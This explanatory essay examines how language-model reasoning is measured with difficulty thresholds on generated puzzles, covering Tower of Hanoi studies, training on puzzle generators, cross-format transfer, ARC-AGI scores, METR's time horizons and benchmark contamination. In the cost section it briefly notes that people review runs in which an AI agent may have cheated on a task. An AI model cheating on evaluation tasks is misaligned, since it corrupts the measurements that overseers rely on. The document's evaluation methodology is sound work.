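The failures are still worth measuring. Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher knows that software could do it but wants to see whether the students can. They also ask how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could manage complex code or several tools at once. Sinha and colleagues likewise treat carrying out a long task as a separate ability. They found that removing earlier turns from a model's context made past mistakes less likely to cause new ones, while telling the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem.

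None of this justifies a general conclusion about reasoning. Most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 handwritten moves, but that wouldn't show that they can't reason. The claim that a model can't write hundreds of moves without error is much narrower than the claim that it has no general method. Lawsen found that several models could write a correct program for 15 disks, although he doesn't report the number of trials, and such programs are common in textbooks.

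Reasoning also comes in degrees. People rely on learned shortcuts too, and how well such shortcuts transfer to new problems matters more than whether they are used. Four puzzles provide little evidence about that transfer. To argue for a fundamental limit, a critic would need evidence from many kinds of task and a reason to expect the limit to persist as models improve.

### Nine puzzles in 2026

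*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports a larger test of this kind. The study tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, each arranged in five or six levels. The puzzles included three of the original four, as well as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and logical formulas. On average, accuracy fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level.

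The study improves on the earlier one by counting complete but wrong answers as "fail" and missing, unfinished or unreadable ones as "collapse". This distinction matters for a model such as Kimi K2, because nearly half of its results were collapses.

Most of the other faults remain:

- The token limit was high enough for the easier levels, and Utsho and colleagues deliberately didn't raise it for the harder ones. Some of the collapses could therefore be answers that ran out of space.
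- The "collapse" category also includes formatting errors, so it can't show whether a model lost track of the puzzle or misplaced a bracket.
- The paper explains when a water-jug puzzle has a solution, but describes no such check for River Crossing or the logical formulas. It notes that random formulas are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable. Near that ratio, roughly half of large random formulas have no solution, so any such formulas at the harder levels would need checking.
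- The text doesn't give the number of trials or say how many disks each level has, so readers can't work out a threshold in disks or its margin of error.

The published grading program for Checker Jumping is also too lenient. It accepts a jump over any checker, but the rules allow a checker to jump only over one of the other colour.

Utsho and colleagues define the threshold as the level where accuracy falls fastest. Even a gently falling curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that accuracy collapsed. An abrupt fall doesn't distinguish real reasoning from shortcuts either. They expect reasoning to decline gradually and shortcuts to fail abruptly, but they note that, under their formula, a fixed accuracy per move leads to a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi.

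### Checking whether the threshold moves

A tester can look for these faults by changing one part of the test at a time and measuring the threshold again.

**Raising the token limit** can show whether lack of space causes the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk doubles the length of the answer, so if space is the cause, doubling the limit should move the threshold by about one disk. If it doesn't move, something else is causing the failures. Another option is to stay well within the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used at most eight disks and allowed 30,000 tokens. At the paper's estimate of five tokens per move, the list of moves for eight disks needs only about 1,300.

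Before testing a model, the tester should run a search program on every puzzle to confirm that it has a solution and to record the length of the shortest one. The tester should also check the grading program against some correct solutions and some that break each rule. These checks would have caught both the impossible crossings and the illegal jumps.

Scoring partial progress gives a more precise estimate of a model's error rate than scoring only perfect solutions. Suppose a model fails all 25 runs with ten disks, and its first mistakes come at move 100 on average. A score of 0 out of 25 shows only that its accuracy is probably below 11%, which puts its error rate above about 0.2% per move. Counting moves gives 25 mistakes in 2,500 moves, an error rate of 1% with a standard error of about 0.2 points. The positions of the mistakes also show whether the error rate rises during a run.

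A tester could change the form of the answer, for example by asking which disk moves at step 700 of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi solution. The rule that Raju and Netrapalli used finds the answer from 700 in binary, 1010111100. The last 1 is in the third place from the right, so disk 3 moves. The answer is one number however many disks there are. If a model answers such questions correctly but can't list the moves for eight disks, it has a general rule but makes mistakes in long lists.

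Changing the whole procedure can move the threshold much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They made each move a separate task, showed the model only what it needed for that move, and discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as bad formatting. They then sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

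1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of four gives 99%. Relatively small models without extended reasoning were enough. A threshold measured in disks therefore means little unless the tester also reports how the model had to produce its answer.

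## When models have practised on the generator

A model cannot have memorized new items, but it may have practised on thousands of others from the same generator. A high threshold then shows that the model can solve that kind of puzzle, but perhaps not that it has any broader skill. Researchers created this situation deliberately by fine-tuning models on Knights and Knaves puzzles, and developers now train models in a similar way on a much larger scale.

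### Training on generated problems

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a program to score the answers, and a tester's generator provides both. *RLVE* (2025) defines a training environment as an input template, a problem generator with an adjustable difficulty level, and a verifier that scores the answer. In its sorting example, a higher level means a longer list. A tester measuring a psychometric function for sorting would write much the same program.

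*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 such generators for both testing and training, covering subjects including algebra, logic, graph theory and common games. *TRON* (2026) adds 520 generators that present their puzzles as images.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times and compares the answers with each other. In one version, answer i gets the weight

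Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, μ is the group's average, and σ is the average distance from μ. If two answers out of eight are correct, each of those gets a weight of 2 and each wrong answer gets −0.67. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves.

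Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, solve this by letting the training program choose the generator's settings as it goes. It favours levels with high "regret". A problem's regret is 0 if the model never solves it, and otherwise the share of its answers that were wrong. If every problem at a level has the same chance p of success and the model answers each one n times, the expected regret is

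R(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p

With the study's eight answers per problem, this is highest when p is about 26%. Training therefore concentrates on levels slightly too hard for the model, much as an adaptive test concentrates its trials near the threshold. The program also creates new levels by changing one setting of a promising level at a time, so the range of training problems grows with the model's ability.

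The clearest results come from a dice task, in which the model calculates the exact probability of an outcome. The researchers trained a small Qwen model for 500 steps of 64 problems each and tested it on two to five dice with 8 to 20 faces. It became nearly perfect with two and three dice, and scored 72.6% with four and 20.7% with five. Linear interpolation between the last two scores puts its 50% threshold at about 4.4 dice. The best rival method, which stayed at its starting difficulty levels, averaged 33.3% over the whole test and scored below 5.5% with four or more dice. Its threshold must have been at roughly three dice, so the choice of training levels raised the threshold by more than one die.

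In another task, the model must find the largest island, or connected group of land squares, on a grid. Frontier learning raised accuracy on the hard grids to 47.2%, while no other method got above 18.2%. On three further tasks, with 200 training steps, its lead in average accuracy was only 4 to 6 points, and on two of them the hardest levels barely benefited.

Faro and colleagues kept the test levels out of training, but they excluded only the exact combinations of settings, so the model could still practise on very similar ones. They also trained each copy of a model on one task and tested it only on that task. The dice results are good evidence of skill at dice problems, but they don't show whether the model got better at other kinds of probability problem.

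### Tests that go beyond the trained items

To find out how far a practised skill extends, a tester has to change more than the random seed. The table shows four kinds of change, with examples for the island puzzle.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Levels beyond the trained range | A 40 × 40 grid, if the training grids were no larger than 15 × 18 |
| Another representation | A list of the land squares' coordinates instead of a drawn grid |
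| Changed rules | Squares that touch only at a corner now count as connected |
| A different task that needs the same operation | Finding the largest group of people linked by chains of friendship |

Testers can go beyond the trained range by changing the generator's settings. If a model has practised on sums of up to ten steps and solves 95% of the ten-step ones, it should solve about 90% of 20-step sums at the same error rate per step. If it solves only 30%, its method may work only in the range it practised on, though Zhao found that longer prompts can also raise the error rate. Developers often don't publish the range they trained on, but the default settings of public generators are a reasonable first guess.

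The altered items may be harder for any model, practised or not. A tester should therefore compare how much training improved performance on each set:

transfer = (threshold shift on altered items) / (threshold shift on the generator's own items)

Suppose a model's threshold was level 6 on both sets before training. If training raises it to level 12 on the generator's own items but only to level 7 on the altered ones, transfer is 1/6, which suggests a narrow routine. A value near 1 would suggest a wider skill.

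Outsiders rarely have a copy of a commercial model from before such training, but they can compare several models. If one model scores far higher than the others on a public generator but no higher on altered versions of it, practice probably explains the lead.

### The same plan in words, as a graph and as code

Suppose you need 5 minutes to fetch a lawnmower, 5 to check the fuel, 15 to check the parts, 5 to start it and an hour to mow the lawn. The two checks can happen at the same time, so the job takes at least 85 minutes, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

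In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) presented problems like this in words, as a graph that lists which step leads to which, and as a Python function with its input. The same method works in all three formats. They trained models with one to eight billion parameters on 1,364 problems in one format, then tested them on 225 problems in each format.

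The models generally improved in the format they had practised, but training on graphs or code did not reliably help with word problems. After practising on graphs alone, one model added up the times of all the steps in a word problem, even those that could happen at the same time.

Lin and colleagues also trained models only on small problems, with no more than 14 steps and connections in total, and tested them on larger ones in the same format. Every training method helped except training on answers without any worked reasoning. But transfer between formats was close to zero or negative. A tester who only made the graphs larger would have seen the threshold rise and concluded that the model had become better at planning, even though it might have shown no improvement when a plan was described to it in words.

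The need to interpret text and convert units in worded problems doesn't explain the lack of transfer, because the researchers compared each trained model with its own untrained version. They left out larger models, which already did fairly well without training, so the size of the gap in current frontier models is unknown.

Practising in two formats worked better than practising in one if graphs came before words. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 69.8% on worded problems after 80 steps of training on them, and 78.2% when the first 40 steps used graphs instead. With the order reversed, its score fell from 53.8% after the 40 steps on words to 43.1% after the 40 steps on graphs, so practice on one generator can damage a related skill.

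GPT-4o matched the specially trained model's score of 78.2% on the worded problems without that training. When Lin and colleagues rewrote the problems in African American Vernacular English, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped to 72.4% and the specially trained model's dropped to 57.3%, so GPT-4o's skill carried over much better to the new wording.

The researchers also tested the small model on physics. After 40 steps of training on worded mathematics questions, it solved 13.5% of 200 physics questions. When half of that training used mathematics in Python instead, it solved 23%. The standard error of this difference is about 4 points, so the more varied practice probably helped. Both results are far below the 55.5% it reached by training on physics itself.

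The training method may matter too. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues in which models trained with reinforcement learning handled changed game rules better than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning. In Lin and colleagues' own experiments, reinforcement learning gave the best results in the practised format, but most of its advantage disappeared in a new one. A model that succeeds with changed rules therefore still needs to be tested in another format.

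### When the model can write a program

As with shift ciphers, a model that can write and run a correct program scores near 100% at every problem size. The flat curve then shows that the model can write the program, and problem size no longer measures difficulty.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tested this on 13 tasks, each with a hidden rule that labels an input "yes" or "no", such as whether a number is prime or whether a string reads the same backwards. The model saw 100 labelled examples and proposed up to five Python programs. The researchers ran each program on another 100 examples, kept the one with the fewest errors, and tested it on 10,000 new inputs. For comparison, they asked the model to label new inputs directly. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking on inputs of length 100.

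| Model's output | Tools allowed | Tasks with 100% accuracy | Palindromes | Nested brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Yes | 10 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Programs | No | 1 of 13 | 50% | 80% |
| Labels | Yes | 0 of 13 | 91% | 59% |
| Labels | No | 0 of 13 | 79% | 57% |

Tools helped most when the model used them to search for a program, running its own code on the examples and correcting its mistakes before proposing an answer. They helped much less when the model labelled inputs directly. A tester who reports that tools were allowed should therefore also report what the model had to produce.

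On some tasks, programs written from inputs of length 10 still worked perfectly at length 100. Neural networks trained on the same examples dropped to about 50% accuracy, which is chance. This is strong evidence that the programs contained the rule rather than just fitting short inputs.

A model can recall a program just as it can recall an answer. In a published example, GPT-5-Thinking tried several simple rules for the prime numbers and then settled on the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method. Singhal and colleagues also changed the task so that the label depended on whether the number plus 47 was prime. Adapting the program takes only one addition, but accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. The drop could be due to recall of the standard test, or to the difficulty of working out from examples alone that the rule adds 47.

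Programs can also store answers. The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship asked people for the shortest programs that solve a set of grid puzzles, each with only a few examples. The organizers expected some entrants to write the correct outputs into their code. To prevent this, they checked the programs on hundreds of new examples for each puzzle, produced by a generator described in *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025). The same check would work on programs written by a model.

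Whether to allow tools depends on what the tester wants to know. A company choosing a system to reconcile its accounts should allow them, because its staff will use the system with tools and care only about correct results. A researcher measuring how reliably a model follows a long procedure without help should forbid tools and check the logs for code that the model ran anyway. The tools must be the same for familiar and new items, and the model should not have internet access if the answers might be online.

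If the model can use tools, the tester needs to vary something that still makes the task harder, such as the number of conditions in a hidden rule. The tester can also vary the number of examples the model sees before it has to apply the rule, in which case the threshold measures how quickly the model learns.

### Whether a practised routine counts as general skill

The model trained on dice problems has some general skill, if that means success that carries over to new problems of the same kind. It solves problems it has never seen, including most of those with four dice. People also become good at arithmetic through practice, and we still consider an accountant's skill real when it came from doing thousands of sums. The source of the skill doesn't matter to someone who needs dice probabilities.

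François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, set a stricter standard in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the latest of these tests, he defined general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how well it performs a particular task. One reason to prefer this standard is that a developer with a generator and enough computing power can raise a model's threshold on many tasks through practice. Those thresholds are weak evidence of how the model would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for.

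These views are compatible if they are about different questions. A threshold measures the level of a skill, while Chollet wants to measure how much experience it took to acquire that skill. A tester who reports a high threshold as evidence of general intelligence confuses skill level with how efficiently the skill was learned.

In the first two ARC-AGI tests, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, ARC-AGI-3's scoring would compare how many actions people and AI systems need, as a measure of how efficiently they learn.

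AI systems have improved quickly on the ARC-AGI benchmarks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the competition results of December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%, while the previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a special set-up.

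Scores depend heavily on that set-up. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. The standard software lets the model carry forward notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and compacted the history of the game. A model that forgets what it has tried will learn slowly, so these scores measure the model and its memory system together.

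*ARC-AGI-3* argues that memorization is impossible on ARC-AGI-1 because each task is unique. This rules out recall of a hidden task, but a model can still practise on the whole family. Moffitt's generator covers all 400 public training tasks from ARC-AGI-1, and an older one mixes parts of such tasks into thousands of variations. Competitors also build their systems for these tests. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that write and test programs for the grid puzzles and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules for the games. They scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but one submission to each competition used a model improved by reinforcement learning.

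Such systems learn new rules from a few examples, which is much closer to Chollet's standard than solving more dice problems. But they may have become good at learning only one kind of rule, in a format their builders knew in advance. Specialization is a less convincing explanation for the results of OpenAI's general-purpose models, though only someone with access to their training data could tell how much they had practised on similar games. A stronger test would be to give the same system an unfamiliar kind of task, without letting its builders adapt it first, and count how many examples or actions it needs.

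## Whether thresholds tell more than benchmark scores

Training on a generator's problems can raise a model's threshold, and training on a benchmark's questions can raise its score, but the higher score reflects less improvement in skill. Which result is better evidence also depends on how precise each one is, how soon models become too good for the test to measure, how well the result predicts others, and how much the test costs to run.

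### Signs of recall in fixed benchmarks

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, looked for faults in 11 well-known benchmarks with 41,871 questions in total. They collected answers from 12 models and used item response theory to estimate a curve for every question:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As in the Rasch model, θ is ability and b is difficulty. The formula adds three parameters: a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, c is the guess rate, and d is the highest accuracy even very able models reach.

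Many questions had unusually high guess rates, meaning that even weak models tended to get them right. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a warning of contamination, but it is weak evidence because answer options that give the solution away would have the same effect. A high guess rate is also hard to distinguish from an easy question with only 12 right-or-wrong answers per question. The method can suggest which benchmarks to check, but it can't show that a model memorized a particular question.

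In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to MMLU's 14,042 multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects. They estimated each question's difficulty separately for 99 older models and 606 newer ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83, whereas sampling error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97. So the questions that were hard for older models differed somewhat from those that were hard for newer ones. Contamination could explain this, since the questions had more opportunity to enter newer models' training data, but so could a change in the subjects that developers train for.

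We cannot tell from either study how much of a score comes from recall, because neither includes matched new questions. A generator produces such questions with no extra work. This is the clearest advantage of thresholds, although new questions only prevent a model from recalling particular items, and it may still have practiced on the same kind of item.

### Rewritten benchmarks

Testers can get part of this advantage by rewriting a benchmark. Two projects from 2024 did this with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For GSM1k, people wrote about 1,000 new problems in the same style. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems than on the old ones, but the leading models of the time showed little difference. GSM-Symbolic turned existing problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. In the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language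 model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) cites GSM-Symbolic among several studies in which seemingly meaningless changes to questions shifted scores drastically.

A rewritten benchmark keeps the realistic wording of the original and lets researchers compare familiar and new items directly. The comparison is also fairly precise. If a model gets 90% right on both GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and 1,000 new ones, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 percentage points, so the test would usually detect a gap of 3 or 4 points.

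But the new problems are about as hard as the old ones, and many models now score high on those. Of the 11 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues studied, GSM8K had the least room left to distinguish better models. A tester who wanted to repeat the comparison today would need a harder benchmark to rewrite, because GSM8K leaves so little room for a gap to appear.

### Precision and ceilings

Like the items in a threshold test, benchmark questions are most informative when the model gets about half of them right. On the curve above, with no guessing or lapses, the information from one answer is

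I = a² P(1 − P)

which is 0.25a² at 50% accuracy and about 0.02a² at 98%. It takes 13 questions at the easier level to provide as much information as one at the harder level. A benchmark can therefore have thousands of questions and still be imprecise for the strongest models.

Zhou and colleagues found this problem. On their scale, few questions had a difficulty above 1, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3. They also compared their model rankings with one based on human preferences. The correlations they report for the stronger models are consistent with a comparison of seven models, or 21 pairs. Ranking the models on all 41,871 questions put 13 of the 21 pairs in the same order as people did, barely better than chance. Using the 1,000 most informative questions put 20 pairs in that order, while using 1,000 random questions did no better than the full set.

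They selected the questions using results from the same models they then ranked, so a test on new models would be more convincing. Still, the result suggests that much of a threshold test's precision comes from using questions of the right difficulty. A fixed benchmark can also have this advantage if it contains enough hard questions.

When a test runs out of hard puzzles, a generator can produce larger ones. This works only if larger puzzles are harder for the model. Shift ciphers have a limit of 13 steps per letter, and puzzle size stops mattering once a model can write and run a program.

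### METR's time horizon

The best-known threshold for language models comes from natural tasks. METR's time horizon uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the dimension is the time a skilled person needs. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the main version has 228 tasks, and about four people typically attempted each one. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempt every task several times, and METR fits a curve for each agent:

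P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, measured by how long it takes a human, and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The agent succeeds with probability q at length h(1/q − 1)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, for example, the 80% threshold is about a tenth of the 50% threshold.

In early 2026, METR put the 50% threshold of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly reached the test's upper limit and few of the tasks were very long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A threshold can therefore also have a ceiling if the tester can't easily make harder items.

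METR (2026) also recalculated the result for Claude Opus 4.6 under different assumptions.

| Change to the analysis | 50% threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out public tasks and correct the human times | 5.3 hours |

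Counting the model's failed short tasks as successes improves its results but lowers its threshold by three hours. METR's curve has no lapse rate to account for occasional failures on easy tasks, so those failures make the curve shallower. There are too few tasks beyond the threshold to constrain the curve there, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

The public tasks, about 15% of the total, are a rough set of familiar items. Recall may not explain the large drop without them, which came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized the research tasks, and the model was generally good at tasks of that type. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% threshold by no more than 10%. The public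 and private tasks are not matched in type or difficulty, so this comparison can't isolate recall.

The rate of progress is more certain than any single threshold. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the thresholds by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies every threshold by that factor, so the growth rate doesn't change. The growth rate could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

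METR published a new assessment in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that they are becoming harder to measure. The assessment includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

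### What is lost when difficulty is measured afterwards

The number of people in a puzzle is known exactly, but METR can only estimate how long a task takes. By its own analysis, 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length. For the 29% of tasks with no valid human time, METR used an expert's estimate, and these estimates are mostly within a factor of four. These errors flatten the curve and lower the 80% threshold, because tasks marked as two hours long include some that take one hour and some that take four. The 50% thresholds of the best models are probably too high, because the longest estimates are likely to be overestimates.

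A tenfold increase in human time may also add more difficulty for a model at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 models with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving a threshold from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

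Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a threshold of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model. It predicts success even less well in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which it was a poor predictor for video tasks and for a broad range of economically relevant work.

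Estimating difficulty from the models' own answers has another weakness, because a question with a wrong answer key looks like a hard question. Paquin and Jain matched 5,984 MMLU questions with an earlier check of the answer keys, which had found errors in 374 of them. The faulty questions had an average difficulty of 1.86 on Paquin and Jain's scale, compared with −0.10 for the rest. A tester who picked the hardest questions to test a strong model would pick many of the faulty ones.

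The general-scales project, which produced the ADeLe method, avoids this error by rating questions on what they demand. But a model that has memorized difficult benchmark questions can still get a higher ability score. Existing questions also differ in many ways at once, so the project can't vary one demand while keeping the others the same.

When the tester sets the difficulty, they can easily produce new items at the same level by changing a random seed. For another 12-hour programming task, METR needs someone to write it and several professionals to attempt it, so comparing familiar and new tasks at each length would be very expensive.

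### Predicting results on other tasks

Benchmark scores predict each other. Kearns analysed many open-weight models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he removed the effect of model size. For each task, he then tried to predict the top fifth of scores from the task's lower scores and the scores on the other tasks. The table shows the average squared error of these predictions on a transformed scale.

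| Basis of the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
| The main patterns in the other scores | 1.47 |
| Kearns's model, which combines size with underlying abilities | 1.16 |

The difference between the last two methods could easily be due to chance. Both did much better than size alone, which suggests that the scores contain information about ability. But contamination could also produce correlations between benchmarks, if developers who train on one public test tend to train on others.

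Paquin and Jain are more critical of MMLU, arguing that its total score mainly reflects the retrieval of facts and is a poor guide to reasoning. Their best evidence is that ability on science and mathematics questions is statistically distinct from ability on the rest. But the two abilities have a correlation of 0.965, so a single score loses little information for most models. They also find that 22% of the top 50 models by total score are not in the top 50 for science and mathematics. But 22.4% of the top models changed when they used random groups of whole subjects of about the same size, so this difference in rankings is not specific to science and mathematics.

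The 0.965 comes from models with between 3.2 million and over 180 billion parameters. Almost any two tests will rank the largest of these above the smallest, but agreement among strong models can be much lower. Zhou and colleagues found that the full set of questions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human preferences when they included weak models, but only 0.24 when they excluded them. People choosing between leading models need agreement among strong models.

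The general-scales team reported in 2025 that its ability ratings predicted success on individual questions better than programs trained on the questions' text did, especially for new benchmarks. This is some evidence that a threshold can predict results beyond the items used to measure it. The new questions still came from benchmarks, so this result doesn't show how well the ratings predict useful work.

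The evidence is thinner for thresholds on generated puzzles. Practice on planning problems drawn as graphs barely improved performance on the same problems in words, so even a small change of format can keep a skill from carrying over. Nobody seems to have measured puzzle thresholds and benchmark scores for the same models and checked which better predicts their performance at work. There is no good reason yet to assume that thresholds are the better predictor.

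### Cost

Running a fixed benchmark takes little work because the questions are already written and each model needs to answer them only once. It can take even less if the questions are well chosen. Zhou and colleagues got their best ranking from about 2% of the full set.

A generator takes time to write and check, but after that new items are free and the tester pays only for the model's answers. For the word-replacement test, those answers cost a few dollars with a small model but could cost thousands with a frontier one. Comparing familiar with new items requires two curves, and so roughly twice as many answers.

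Thresholds on natural tasks take the most work to measure. METR runs each task about six times per model, around 1,000 runs in total, and people review runs in which the agent may have cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, not counting the earlier work of timing skilled professionals on the tasks. METR says it has to skip some models because its capacity is limited.

### What fixed benchmarks do better

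A generator needs a program that can compute the correct answer, which rules out most of what people ask language models about. No program can write unlimited new questions about contract law or the causes of a war and reliably mark the answers. A typical psychometric function covers one kind of puzzle, while MMLU covers 57 subjects. To match that breadth, a tester would need a separate generator for each skill and would still miss the skills that depend on judgment.

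For some of these questions, the user also wants the model to rely on memory. Someone who asks which drugs interact with warfarin needs a model that learned the answer in training and can recall it accurately. A tester might still want to know whether the model learned the fact or only the wording of one question, and rewording the question is enough to find out.

Fixed sets of tasks can also come from real jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. This result is a reason not to rely on benchmark scores, but it also came from a fixed set of tasks. Epoch learned more from those tasks about whether to give these models its work than it could have from a threshold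 on logic puzzles.

Thresholds on generated items are better evidence than benchmark scores, but on a narrower question. They can show whether a model's skill at a defined task extends to new and harder items. To find out whether a model is useful in a particular job, it is better to test it on realistic tasks from that job, preferably unpublished ones.

### Judging a published threshold

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for judging thresholds like METR's, including whether the tasks represent real ones and whether equal steps on the scale mean the same thing everywhere along it. The checklist below is for thresholds meant to separate skill from memory. The right-hand column applies it to an invented report on a model that solves seating puzzles, in which each guest is willing to sit next to only some of the others.

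| Question | Invented report |
|---|---|
| Does only one property change between levels? | Yes. It is the number of guests, and adding irrelevant text to short puzzles made no difference. |
| Are the items new to the model? | Yes. The tester generated them after the model's release and removed duplicates. |
| Did a program check the items and the grading? | Yes. Every puzzle has exactly one solution. |
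| Do the levels extend beyond the threshold? | **No.** The largest puzzles have 12 guests, and the model still solves 66% of them. |
| Does the margin of error rest on independent items? | Yes. There are 100 different puzzles at each level, with one answer to each. |
| Does the report account for guesses, slips and unreadable answers? | Yes. The puzzles require open answers, and the report lists three unreadable ones separately. |
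| Does it state the prompt, the token limit and the tools allowed? | Yes. The model had no tools, and no answer reached the limit. |
| Does the conclusion allow for practice on similar items? | **No.** The puzzles come from a popular public generator at its default settings, but the report claims "strong general reasoning". |

Of 100 puzzles at each size, the model solved 99 with 4 guests, 97 with 6, 92 with 8, 81 with 10 and 66 with 12. A logistic curve through these results crosses 50% at about 13.3 guests, with a 95% interval from 12.2 to 14.4. The report gives these figures as its main result, but the whole interval is above the tested range, so they depend on accuracy continuing to fall along the same curve. Accuracy could instead drop to zero at 13 guests or level off at 60%.

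The results also don't establish general reasoning, because the model may have solved thousands of seating puzzles from this generator in training, and the report includes no altered versions that would show how far the skill extends. The tester could fix both problems by adding puzzles with 14, 16 and 18 guests and writing a version about scheduling meetings under the same kinds of rules. For now, the results show only that the model can solve more than half of this generator's puzzles with up to 12 guests.
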